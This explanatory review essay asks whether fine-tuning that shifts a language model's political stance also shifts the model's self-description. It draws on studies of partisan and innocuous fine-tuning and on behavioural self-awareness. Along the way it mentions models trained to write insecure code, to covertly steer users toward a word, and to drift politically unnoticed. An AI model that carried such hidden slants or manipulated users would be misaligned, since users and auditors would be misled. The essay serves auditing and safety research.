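# Whether fine-tuning that shifts a language model's political or moral stance also shifts how the model describes itself

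## The question and the terms it needs

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. Companies and researchers use it to adapt a general model to a particular trade or a company's policy. It can also shift the model's stance, meaning the position its answers take on political or moral questions, as measured from outside. Sometimes this happens even when the examples don't cover those questions. Researchers have also found that some fine-tuned models can describe a behaviour they learned from examples, such as always choosing the riskier bet, even though nobody had described it to them. It is much less clear whether this ability extends to politics and morals. When fine-tuning shifts a model's stance, does the model's description of itself shift too?

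In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, academic answers that favour free markets. One answer, on the best tax base, includes a warning that taxes on capital income carry large efficiency costs. They checked that the set covered only economics. After fine-tuning, the model's answers to questions about criminal justice nevertheless moved right by 0.32 on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

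Suppose someone asks the same model where it stands politically. It might say "on the right", which would fit its shift on criminal justice. It might also say "in the centre", or that it is an AI and holds no political views. According to *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), ChatGPT disclaims any political orientation when users ask directly, though its answers to questionnaires repeatedly lean left. So we can't infer from the shift on criminal justice what the model will say about itself. If a model's self-description did shift with its political stance, an auditor could detect unintended political drift just by asking the model, which would take very little effort.

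### What fine-tuning changes

Inside a language model, text becomes long lists of numbers, and each layer transforms the list it receives by multiplying it with large tables of learned numbers, the weights. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. The add-on is a LoRA adapter. In the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, an adapted layer computes

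h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

Here x is the list of k numbers that enters the layer, and h is the list of d numbers that leaves it. W is the frozen table, with d rows and k columns. A and B are the two small tables that training adjusts. A reduces x to r numbers, where r is called the rank, and B expands those r numbers to d. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the layer can add BAx to its old output, Wx, as a correction. The constant α scales this correction.

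W holds d × k numbers, while the adapter holds only r(d + k). If W is a square table 12,288 numbers wide, a size that Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, it has about 151 million weights, and a rank-1 adapter has 24,576.

B starts at zero, so an adapted model begins as an exact copy of the original, and anyone who later subtracts BA gets the original back. This is useful here because an acquired lean is a change of stance, relative to the model before fine-tuning, that is not named in the training data. Without the earlier model, we can't tell what training changed. Not every experiment gives researchers this access to the weights. Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose inner workings outsiders can't inspect, and used LoRA adapters when they repeated the work on Gemma 3, an open model from Google.

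### How a stance gets a number

Most answers on political issues come as prose. To score them, researchers often use an LLM judge, which is another language model that reads the answer together with scoring instructions and returns a number. The instructions can be long. For example, those for scoring harmful answers in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) define harm, describe five levels of it, and give sample answers for each level.

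The measure of change is then a subtraction. Graham and colleagues have both the original and the fine-tuned model answer each question several times, average the judge's scores for each model, and compute

Δ = (mean score, fine-tuned model) − (mean score, original model)

Averaging Δ over all the questions on a topic gives figures like the 0.32 for criminal justice.

Graham and colleagues used GPT-4.1 itself as the judge, and they warn that judges may have political leanings of their own. If a judge scores everything 0.05 too far left, subtracting one mean from the other cancels the error. Subtraction doesn't correct for a judge that detects right-wing phrasing more readily than left-wing phrasing, so they also ran a version without a judge, in which the model chooses between a left-coded and a right-coded option and a script counts the answer letters. This version showed the same pattern.

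A model may not even have a single stance to measure. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models the 75 policy questions of Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire, and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. The models agreed most with the left and progressively less towards the right. When they had to vote on actual referendums, they agreed most with the parties of the centre. Two of them voted No on 83–94% of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones, which looks like an aversion to change that a left–right scale doesn't measure. "The model's stance" therefore means its stance on a particular instrument, and a before-and-after comparison has to use the same instrument both times.

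### Saying what the data only implied

Describing a political or moral lean that no training example mentions is a form of out-of-context reasoning. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines this as reaching a conclusion that requires real reasoning when that reasoning is absent from the context window, the text the model is currently processing. The reasoning instead happens inside the network, or happened earlier, during training.

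The inductive form is the relevant one here. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". No single document was enough to identify a place. The model could still state that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, with none of those distances in the prompt and no chance to reason in writing. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers asked the same questions about the other labels and counted how often the model still gave the target answer.

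Treutlein and colleagues' general set-up consists of a hidden fact z, training documents that depend on z without stating it, and test questions in a different form, which a model can answer well only if it has learned z. Some test questions, which they call reflection questions, ask for z directly, and the training data contained none of these. Models beat the baselines on all five tasks, though their ability to infer z was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complicated structures.

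The economics case fits this setup fairly well. The free-market slant is z, and the 200 answers are the documents. A question about policing tests whether the model applies z to a new topic, while a question about the model's own political position is a reflection question. Both depend on the same hidden fact, but a model could pass one and fail the other.

In one respect, a political lean looks harder for a model to name than Paris. Every distance question mentioned City 50337, so the model had a label to attach its inference to. The economics answers contain no label for the slant, and they aren't about the model. The closest task in *Connecting the Dots* uses numbers generated by a mixture of two functions, without a name for either in the data. Models listed the functions at better than baseline rates, so they can sometimes overcome the lack of a label.

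When the hidden fact is the model's own behaviour, the ability is called behavioural self-awareness. The model can describe a behaviour it learned from examples, even though its training data never described that behaviour and the prompt contains no examples of it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) summarises the first such result, in which models trained to take the risky option could report being risky.

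### Four things to ask a model for

Stance measurements collect a model's answers on issues, such as the economics model's answer when asked whether longer prison sentences reduce crime.

A self-label is the answer a model gives when asked where it stands, and it places the model on a scale or in a camp. Survey research has standard wordings for this question. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), 791 language-model personas answered an adapted Spanish survey item that asked them to place themselves from 1, the furthest left in Spanish politics, to 10, the furthest right. All 791 gave a valid whole number. Prompts had assigned these personas, so the result shows that models will fill in such a scale, but not how a model with no assigned character would describe itself.

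A change report is a model's statement of how training changed it. In a sample question for models fine-tuned on gambles, Bozoukov and colleagues tell the model that fine-tuning has made it behave in a particular way when choosing between two lotteries, and ask which way.

The last term is the cause of the change, meaning which training examples produced it and how. If the economics model said, "I have moved to the right because my developers wanted a conservative assistant," its change report would be accurate but the cause it gave would be false, because the change came from training on a set of answers about taxes and markets.

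Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the next. A self-label requires no knowledge of training, so a model could correctly call itself right of centre with no indication that its stance had ever been different. A change report requires a comparison with the earlier model, or a good guess. A model can also produce a plausible story about causes just from the many descriptions in its training data of how companies train chatbots.

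Political questionnaires combine a position on an issue with a self-description. "Longer sentences deter crime" is a claim about sentencing, and "I lean right" is a claim about the speaker. "I support longer sentences", which is the kind of answer a questionnaire collects, is both. For example, *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an ideology test item stating that owning private property is a basic human right. The item is about property, but a model's reply marking how far it agrees is also about the model.

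Tests of a model's stance and of its self-description can overlap closely. Vaugrante and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2, a survey of 36 statements about values such as care, loyalty and authority. The prompt had the models rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement "describes you or your opinions". In one of the self-assessment prompts, the models rated how well a statement "describes you", with the same five response labels and closing instruction. If scores on both move after fine-tuning, they may agree partly because the two questions are nearly the same. Vaugrante and colleagues average that self-assessment prompt with three other formats, including one in which the model reveals a trait by replying in French or German, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

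Questionnaires also force a choice. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) describes a Llama model that produced balanced text on all 84 political prompts when it was free to hedge. An agree-or-disagree item does not allow hedging, and the paper argues that such a test cannot distinguish a real lean from a default that happens to correlate with one. This objection is stronger against a single measurement than against a comparison. If fine-tuning changes which side a model chooses when forced to, then training has changed something, whether that is a lean or a default.

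The cleaner design measures the model's stance from its answers or choices on the issue, measures its self-label with a question that mentions no issue, and avoids shared wording between the two measures.

Even then, nobody should expect the two to match exactly. In *A Political Spectrograph* (2025), a study of ideology in the United States, people's overall self-placement strongly predicted their average agreement with policies, yet the policy measure was still more liberal than the labels people gave themselves. A single label can also hide differences between issues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the model Mistral Large took liberal positions on healthcare, immigration and abortion but a strongly conservative one on policing. That model could defensibly describe itself as "moderate", but the label would be a poor guide to what it will write about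 the police.

### Asked and told

Work on behavioural self-awareness sometimes calls a self-description "unprompted" when the model was asked a question but received no description or examples of the behaviour. The term does not mean that the model brought the subject up. Vaugrante and colleagues refer to the absence of in-context examples, and Bozoukov and colleagues refer to the absence of explicit supervision.

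A comparison that Graham and colleagues ran for another purpose shows how a prompt can tell a model its stance. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics questions with their slanted answers, presented as the model's own earlier replies. If the model then called itself right-leaning, it could be inferring that from those replies. A fine-tuned model with no such replies in its prompt has to answer from its weights, though its answer could still be a guess.

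Questions also leak information, some more than others. The lottery question from Bozoukov and colleagues reveals that the model was fine-tuned and that the fine-tuning concerned gambles, so the model only has to choose between two directions. A political version, "Has training moved you to the left or to the right?", presupposes a shift and names the axis. An open question such as "Describe your outlook" reveals almost nothing, so a correct reply to it is much better evidence than a correct reply to the loaded question.

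Volunteering a change in stance is a step beyond reporting it when asked. An experiment that asks only direct questions doesn't test whether a model would, for example, interrupt a conversation about tax to mention that its politics had drifted.

### Tracking

A self-description tracks the stance if it moves in the same direction and by a comparable amount. To put a number on this, place both on one scale and divide:

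tracking ratio = (change in self-rating) ÷ (change in measured stance)

Here is an invented example, on a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Before fine-tuning, the model's answers average 0.60 and it rates itself at 0.55. After fine-tuning, the answers average 0.20, a move of 0.40 to the right. The self-rating falls to 0.45, a move of 0.10 in the same direction. The ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25, so the self-description has covered a quarter of the distance. The other outcomes, equally invented, look like this:

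| Self-rating after fine-tuning (0.55 before) | Change in self-rating | Ratio | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | −0.40 | 1.00 | Moved as far as the stance |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0.25 | Right direction, a quarter of the distance |
| 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No movement |
| 0.65 | +0.10 | −0.25 | Wrong direction |
| 0.05 | −0.50 | 1.25 | Overshoot |

Comparing changes has an advantage over comparing levels because it is not affected by a constant gap between a model's label for itself and its answers. A model might, for example, always label itself a little to the right of its answers, as people tend to.

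The Spanish survey item runs from 1 (left) to 10 (right), so a self-rating of x becomes (10 − x)/9 on the scale used above. One step on the item equals 0.11, so the invented move of 0.10 is smaller than a single step and would show up only in an average over many replies. Small moves are even harder to see when many answers cluster at the centre. In one of the two groups of personas, 41% answered exactly 5, compared with 22% of the people in the October 2026 survey.

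The ratio also inherits every weakness of the stance measure used to calculate it. When Graham and colleagues repeated the free-market training on Gemma 3, the rightward shift was 0.04 by the judge's scores but 0.18 by forced choices between two options. If the self-rating had moved right by 0.04 (another invented figure), the ratio would be about 1 using the judge's scores and about 0.2 using the forced choices. When the stance has hardly moved, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless.

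Published work often reports a correlation instead. Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between measured and self-assessed harmfulness across 15 models. A rank correlation measures only whether the models that score higher on one measure also tend to score higher on the other. It could reach a perfect 1 even if every self-rating had moved a tenth as far as the behaviour, so it is good evidence about the direction of the shift in self-ratings but not about its size.

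Vaugrante and colleagues excluded text-only answers to their numerical questions, such as a statement that an AI language model has no scale rating. This could matter a good deal for politics, because ChatGPT readily disclaims any political orientation. If a model declines to give a number nine times in ten before fine-tuning and one time in ten afterwards, it has changed how it describes itself, even if the average of its numerical replies stays the same. The refusal rate should therefore be reported alongside the ratio.

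## How fine-tuning moves a model's political or moral stance

Researchers first shifted models' political stances deliberately, by training them on openly partisan text. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots. Most scored left of centre on most tests, whichever company had built them. Rozado then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make three versions of GPT-3.5, to test whether training could change a model's political position.

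Rozado fine-tuned LeftWingGPT on magazines such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker*, books by writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5. RightWingGPT was trained on *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, work by Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell, and a matching set of generated answers. Each training set contained more than 30,000 snippets, or about 7 million tokens (words or pieces of words). A third model, DepolarizingGPT, was trained mostly on the work of a think tank and on generated answers meant to integrate the two sides. All three models took roughly the political positions Rozado intended.

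Some chatbots refuse test items by describing themselves as having no political preferences. About a third of GPT-4's replies were unusable, mostly for this reason. Rozado's script repeated such an item up to ten times, until the model picked an allowed answer. That is a sensible way to complete a questionnaire, but it discards the disclaimers, so the scores don't show whether RightWingGPT disclaimed politics less often than GPT-3.5 did.

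In *PoliTune*, Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) trained only LoRA adapters for two open models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. They took posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative user base, and from Democratic-leaning forums on Reddit. A larger model filtered the posts and wrote an instruction that each one could plausibly answer, which gave about 9,000 right-leaning and 11,000 left-leaning examples. Because social media posts are messy, the larger model also wrote cleaner partisan answers and paired each with an answer from the opposite side. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to favour the first answer over the second. Both kinds of data moved the models in the intended direction on the Political Compass, a 62-item test with an economic and a social score. Training on text without instructions was much less effective.

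One of Agiza and colleagues' test prompts was "Tell me about your political ideology and explain the reason." The Mistral model with right-leaning training called itself a conservative and discussed the Constitution, the free market and gun rights. The one with left-leaning training called itself a libertarian, although it also described public education as a fundamental right of every child. In American politics, "libertarian" on its own usually suggests support for free markets, though Agiza and colleagues use the phrase "left-leaning libertarian" in one of their filtering prompts.

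These are only two quoted replies, with no count of how often the models answered that way. The training data also came close to stating the political label. In one right-leaning example, the speaker trusts think tanks that "share my values" and names the Heritage Foundation. A model that has learned to write as an avowed conservative can call itself conservative without inferring anything, so this shift isn't an acquired lean in the sense defined earlier.

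### Spillover from one topic to another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used far less data in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*. They built IdeoINST, a set of about 6,000 questions on crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race and science, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. For a question about whether the criminal justice system treats black people less fairly than white people, the left-leaning answer points to systemic bias, and the right-leaning answer recommends judging each case on its evidence. Neither answer names a political camp. Fine-tuning on a thousand examples was enough to shift the stances of both Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 shifted more.

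More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues report that a model could pick up an ideology from one topic and apply it to unrelated ones.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network, in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*. For each IdeoINST topic they trained a left and a right version of the same model, ran both over the same text, and recorded how strongly each neuron in certain layers responded. A neuron's score is the typical size of the difference between the two versions:

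S = √( Σ (a_right − a_left)² / T )

Here a_right and a_left are the neuron's activations at one token in the two versions, and the sum runs over all T answer tokens. For each topic, they selected roughly the top 5% of neurons. They called the neurons selected for all six topics general political neurons and the rest topic-specific. The general neurons made up about 4.35% of all neurons and the topic-specific ones 0.65%, so nearly nine-tenths of the neurons selected for any one topic were selected for all six.

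To test whether these neurons affect the model's answers, the researchers copied their activations from a model fine-tuned toward right-wing views into the original model as it wrote. Copying the general neurons moved answers to the right on every topic, while copying the topic-specific ones mainly affected their own topic. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with the general neurons frozen and reported that this reduced spillover by about 20%. For Llama-3.1-8B, their error measure fell from an average of 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 points, or about a third. Freezing randomly chosen neurons didn't lower it.

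A shared internal component probably accounts for part of the spillover, though about two-thirds of the spillover remained after the freezing. I would be careful with the word "political", since the score only compares left-trained with right-trained models. Some of the shared neurons could be ones that almost any fine-tuning changes, and ruling that out would require a comparison between models trained on non-political text, such as two sets of recipes.

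A model's label for its own politics could in principle also draw on a shared component. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, and their template for generating answers rules out such labels by asking for a politically leaning perspective "without directly mentioning the political leaning".

All of this work used openly political material. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos criticize earlier research for mostly reducing political views to left versus right and often relying on explicit ideological prompts. Explicit material has a further drawback for studying self-description, because a model trained on arguments about immigration or race has little left to infer about its own political lean.

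### Leans from data about something else

Graham and colleagues used training data with little openly political content. They made 22 models by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 50 to 200 examples at a time, with four passes over the data. The free-market economics set described earlier was one of many datasets they used. The 200 economics questions had right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers. Other sets covered taste in music, food safety, business finance, workplace policy and the marketing of supplements.

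Δ is the measured shift, and negative values are moves to the right. Each model answered each question five times. A shift on a topic counted as real if its 95% interval, calculated by resampling the questions, excluded zero. All thirty shifts from economics training in the table below meet this criterion. The last two columns are for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning, with five of the training examples in its prompt.

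| Topic | Right-leaning training | Left-leaning training | Balanced training | Right-leaning examples in prompt | Left-leaning examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.20 | −0.04 | +0.03 | +0.14 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 | −0.08 | +0.13 |
| Science and technology | −0.18 | +0.21 | −0.04 | −0.02 | +0.15 |
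| Moral foundations | −0.15 | +0.16 | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| History before 1900 | −0.20 | +0.23 | −0.05 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 | 0.00 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Relationships | −0.19 | +0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 | +0.15 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.14 |

Graham and colleagues give average shifts of −0.19 for the right-leaning data and +0.17 for the left-leaning data. The averages of the columns above are slightly larger in magnitude, at −0.20 and +0.19. Repeated evaluations of the same set-up differ by a few hundredths. For example, the right-trained model's shift on criminal justice was −0.28, −0.31 and −0.32 in different rounds. Comparisons of a self-rating with these numbers should be at least that noisy.

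The shift also appeared in answers to everyday questions about food and holidays. Answers to control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The models' scores on school mathematics also stayed within one percentage point of the original's, so the training hadn't simply damaged the models.

Some individual answers were much more extreme than the average. The researchers asked the models eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", twenty times each. A judge marked 28% of the right-trained model's answers as extreme, compared with about 1% of the left-trained model's and none of the original model's.

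Evidence on moral stance is more limited. Answers to the moral foundations questions shifted about as much as answers to the others, but the judge scored them on the same right-to-left scale. The scores therefore reveal much more about the political leaning of the model's moral answers than about how highly it rates care or loyalty. The moral-values questionnaire that Vaugrante and colleagues used comes closer to measuring those priorities.

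Graham and colleagues tested three training sets that an ordinary company might plausibly use. Two contained 62 questions on matters like portfolio allocation and pricing, with right- or left-leaning answers, and they produced 73% and 78% of the shift from the corresponding economics set. The third contained 50 answers in the voice of a human resources consultant and moved the model left by 0.15, about 90% of the left-leaning economics effect. Its examples include a dispute over an employee's pronouns and a question about why women leave the firm, and the answers take recognisable sides, so I find the finance result more surprising.

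Elsewhere, even preferences about sports teams have shifted a model's political answers after fine-tuning.

### The balanced data

The most awkward result, in the fourth column of the table, is that training on the balanced answers moved the model right on all ten topics, by 0.05 on average, even though those answers weigh efficiency against fairness without taking a side. Graham and colleagues infer that even balanced economics has right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1's starting position.

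The original model's starting position may explain most of the balanced version's shift to the right. On economics questions held back from training, the original model scored 0.54, slightly left of the midpoint, and the balanced version scored 0.50. Reaching the centre meant moving right, even if the training data contained no hidden conservatism. Tone also seems to matter. When the researchers rewrote the balanced answers in a chatbot's usual style without changing the content, the average shift shrank to less than 0.02.

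A move to the centre can't fully explain the balanced model's results, though. On 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views, it scored 0.28 for extremity, the same as the right-trained model and three times the original model's score. It gave no extreme answers to the eight open questions, which were not leading. Perhaps the academic style made the model more likely to go along with a leading question. Rozado warns that a score near the centre can come from consistently moderate views or from strong views that cancel out.

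For the balanced model, "I'm in the centre" would be an accurate self-label, and "training moved me to the right" would be an accurate change report. An auditor who asked only for the self-label would miss the drift.

### Comparing training with prompting

Graham and colleagues used the prompted model to find out how much of the shift GPT-4.1 could produce without any training. They deliberately made the comparison generous to the prompted model by telling it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics, not only economics.

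On new economics questions, five examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. With right-leaning data, the shift was −0.21 from prompting and −0.26 from fine-tuning. With left-leaning data, it was +0.17 and +0.24. On other topics, left-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model left by 0.15 on average, not far short of fine-tuning, while right-leaning examples moved it by about 0.01.

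The researchers recommend prompting as a quick way to preview how fine-tuning will shift a model's stance. That looks like good advice for the left-leaning data. But a developer who relied on it for the right-leaning data would have approved the dataset, because prompting produced almost no shift overall. On criminal justice, where fine-tuning produced its largest shift, prompting moved the model slightly in the opposite direction.

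Given five free-market answers and an explicit instruction to carry their values over, the original GPT-4.1 still didn't answer like a conservative on crime or health. Either it didn't infer the conservative lean, or it did and its earlier training kept it from answering that way. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but the difference matters for self-description because in the second case the model might be able to name a lean that it wouldn't act on.

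### How robust the shift is

By the judge's scores, the shift was much smaller on Gemma 3. Left-leaning economics moved it by +0.09, right-leaning economics by −0.04, and balanced economics by −0.06, so the balanced data moved Gemma further right than the right-leaning data did. On forced choices, the right-leaning data moved it further right, as expected, with a shift of −0.18 compared with −0.07 for the balanced data. Larger adapters and longer training increased the effect.

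Graham and colleagues also used OpinionsQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from surveys of the American public by the Pew Research Center. They compared the model's probabilities for each answer with the answers that Democrats and Republicans gave:

closeness to a group = 1 − (average distance between the model's answers and the group's)

For the original GPT-4.1, closeness to Democrats minus closeness to Republicans was 0.047. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics lowered this difference to 0.008, fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised it to 0.072, and fine-tuning on the balanced set lowered it to 0.034. These shifts are small and in the expected order. The measurement did not involve an LLM judge.

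After right-leaning training, the model's closeness to Republicans on this survey rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its closeness to Democrats stayed at 0.71. This left it about equally close to both parties. If the model described itself as leaning right, that would overstate its position on this survey, although the description fits its answers on criminal justice quite well.

Diluting the fine-tuning data weakened the shift, especially in the right-trained model. When the researchers mixed the economics examples one to one with generic advice on subjects like programming and productivity, the left-trained model kept about half its shift and still leaned measurably left on all ten topics. The right-trained model kept a measurable shift on only two, environment and science. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning data lost more of their effect because those data pushed against GPT-4.1's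 existing lean.

### The missing self-label

Graham and colleagues don't report asking a model to label its own politics or to say how training changed it, in either the main text or the appendices. Their closest questions ask for an opinion about a group or a policy. The appendices do include questions about a model's attitude to itself, such as whether it minds being shut down, but these come from separate work on models that claim to be conscious, and Graham and colleagues used them only to check their prompting method. So although their study is the best evidence that innocuous data can shift a model's politics, it provides no evidence on whether the model can detect the shift.

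Oddly, the training also shifted the models' choices about physical direction, which would complicate any attempt to ask them about their politics. In a test described in the appendices, the researchers gave the models 160 of these choices, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model chose "right" over "left" 44.5% of the time. This rose to 49% after right-leaning economics training and fell to 36% after left-leaning training. Choices between port and starboard shifted similarly in the right-trained models, while choices between east and west didn't change.

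The economics answers seem to have strengthened the model's association with the word "right". That is suggestive, because a self-label needs some link between the slant and the word. But a model with a general pull towards the word "right" will choose it more often when asked about its politics, whether or not it has any information about its own answers. A careful test would also ask for the self-label in words like "conservative" or "progressive", and would use the fork-in-the-road question as a control.

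### Scores that move without a political cause

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt the assumption made so far, that a model has acquired a lean when its political score moves. The researchers fine-tuned four small open models on eight datasets. Four datasets were political: news articles labelled by lean, political conversations, political question-and-answer sessions, and summaries of political news. Each had a neutral counterpart for the same kind of task, which were, in order, film reviews, general conversation, mathematics problems, and summaries of scientific papers. The researchers then collected nearly 2,700 results on the Political Compass, using ten phrasings of the question.

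Training on neutral data, which should have left the scores unchanged, changed them about as often as training on political data did. Across the economic and social scores of all four models, neutral training produced a significant change in 26 of 32 cases and political training in 24.

Fine-tuning on non-political data sometimes caused large changes, and it moved the economic scores of Llama 3 and Mistral more than political data did. Mathematics problems moved Llama 3's score by 3.2 points on a scale from −10 to +10, while political questions and answers moved it by 0.4. Summaries of scientific papers moved Mistral's score by 4.3 points, and summaries of political news moved it by 2.4. Gemma's results were closer to what one would hope for, since film reviews left its economic score almost unchanged and the labelled news articles moved it by 1.5 points.

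Kamal and colleagues' results show that a significant change on this test is weak evidence that the training data had a political slant. But I think they go too far in concluding that the political content of the data makes no difference. The neutral and political versions of a model often differed significantly, so content did affect the final score. The number of significant changes also depends on the threshold. At the stricter level of 0.01, which they mention in one example, Gemma's social score changed significantly after three of the political datasets and only one of the neutral ones.

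The researchers leave open why fine-tuning on mathematics would move a political score. One possibility is that fine-tuning changes how a model uses the answer options. The test presents propositions such as "The freer the market, the freer the people" and asks how far the model agrees. If training makes the model agree more readily, or choose "strongly" more often, its total score can change even if what it would write about markets does not. This explanation is consistent with the findings that the phrasing of the question also changed the scores, and that for Gemma and Mistral the effect of fine-tuning depended on the phrasing.

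If the Llama model trained on mathematics were asked whether its politics had changed, "no" would arguably be the right answer, because its training data contained no politics. The tracking ratio would still be zero, but counting that as a failure of self-knowledge would misinterpret the test.

The same problem appears in Graham and colleagues' Gemma results. Fine-tuning on accurate, scientific answers about food safety moved Gemma's judge-scored politics right by 0.03, almost as much as the 0.04 from fine-tuning on right-leaning economics. Those scores alone don't show that the economics slant had any effect. The forced choices do separate the two, with shifts of about 0.02 for food safety and 0.18 for right-leaning economics.

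The left- and right-leaning economics sets share the same questions, tone and training recipe, so anything that fine-tuning does regardless of slant should affect the models trained on both. The gap between the two models is therefore a better measure of the slant's effect, and it is 0.36 for GPT-4.1 (0.17 plus 0.19) and about 0.13 for Gemma. This part of the shift comes from the training answers, so a model could have learned it and might be able to describe it.

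"Left" and "right" may be the wrong words for what a fine-tuned model learned. One of the music datasets consists of 150 answers on aesthetics from someone who reveres classical music and looks down on popular taste. Training on it moved GPT-4.1 to the right on relationships, by 0.19, and to the left on the environment and non-Western politics, by 0.08 and 0.10. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model had taken on the character of a snobbish music professor, who doesn't belong neatly to either side. This model could not describe its politics accurately in one word, and it would report the effect of training better by saying that it had become a bit of a snob.

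## Models that name behaviours they were never told about

Experiments on other behaviours give reason to think that a fine-tuned model might describe its own political lean. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, with no descriptions of it in the training data, and then asked the models about themselves. Lindsey, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), quotes one of their questions: "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" A model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking". Another, trained on flawed programs, could state "The code I write is insecure", according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

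Bozoukov and colleagues repeated three of these tasks on open models. In the risk task, the training answer is always the riskier option, such as a 50% chance of a large reward instead of a smaller certain one, and is never labelled as risky. In the code task, the model learns to write software with security holes. In the third, a conversation game called Make Me Say, the model tries to get its partner to say a target word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself or letting the partner guess the aim.

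The test questions are short, such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" For the game, the model has to pick from a list of ten the word it was trained to get the user to say, or give a dictionary definition of that word. The game questions are probably the hardest, because the model has to identify a goal it pursued in training but never stated.

### How little training it takes

Bozoukov and colleagues looked for the smallest change to a model that would still produce these self-descriptions. They put a rank-1 LoRA adapter, the smallest possible, into a single layer and compared it with a much larger adapter across all layers. The table shows the share of answers that correctly named the behaviour. The last two rows show results for a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations, used instead of the adapter.

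| What changes the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, "ring" | Game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Larger adapter in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Steering vector extracted from the rank-1 adapter | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Steering vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

The smallest adapter did about as well as the large one except in the game. The comparison slightly favours the small adapter, because the researchers report whichever layer worked best for each task. They also ran the tasks on three different models (9, 32 and 27 billion parameters), so the fall in scores from left to right reflects both task difficulty and differences between the models.

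The formula for a rank-1 adapter makes it less surprising that a steering vector can replace one. An adapted layer adds the correction (α/r)BAx to its output. When r is 1, Ax is a single number, so the correction always points along B and only its size and sign vary with the input. A steering vector keeps the size and sign constant too, so the result shows that this variation wasn't necessary.

### The steering-vector account

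Stronger evidence comes from *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, in which Wang and colleagues used adapters of rank 64 on Gemma 3 12B. Such an adapter can push activations in 64 independent directions, and the directions it uses can vary with the text. The researchers recorded what a single-layer adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. They compared the 40 additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for those at right angles and −1 for opposites. Nearly every pair scored close to 1 or −1, which means the adapter used only one of its 64 available directions, even on the unrelated passage.

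Wang and colleagues also looked at which words that direction makes more likely. For a model trained to choose safely, the top ten included "cautious", "cautions", "lowering" and words for reduction in Chinese and Kannada. They also included "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution. Steering vectors trained from scratch, without an adapter, also made the model describe itself as risky or safe.

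They call their proposed explanation a fuzzy hypothesis. The original model already represents the general concept of caution, and many of its internal processes use that representation. Training on cautious choices finds a vector that activates it. The model then chooses cautiously and also describes itself as cautious, without separate training on self-description, because both outputs depend on the same representation.

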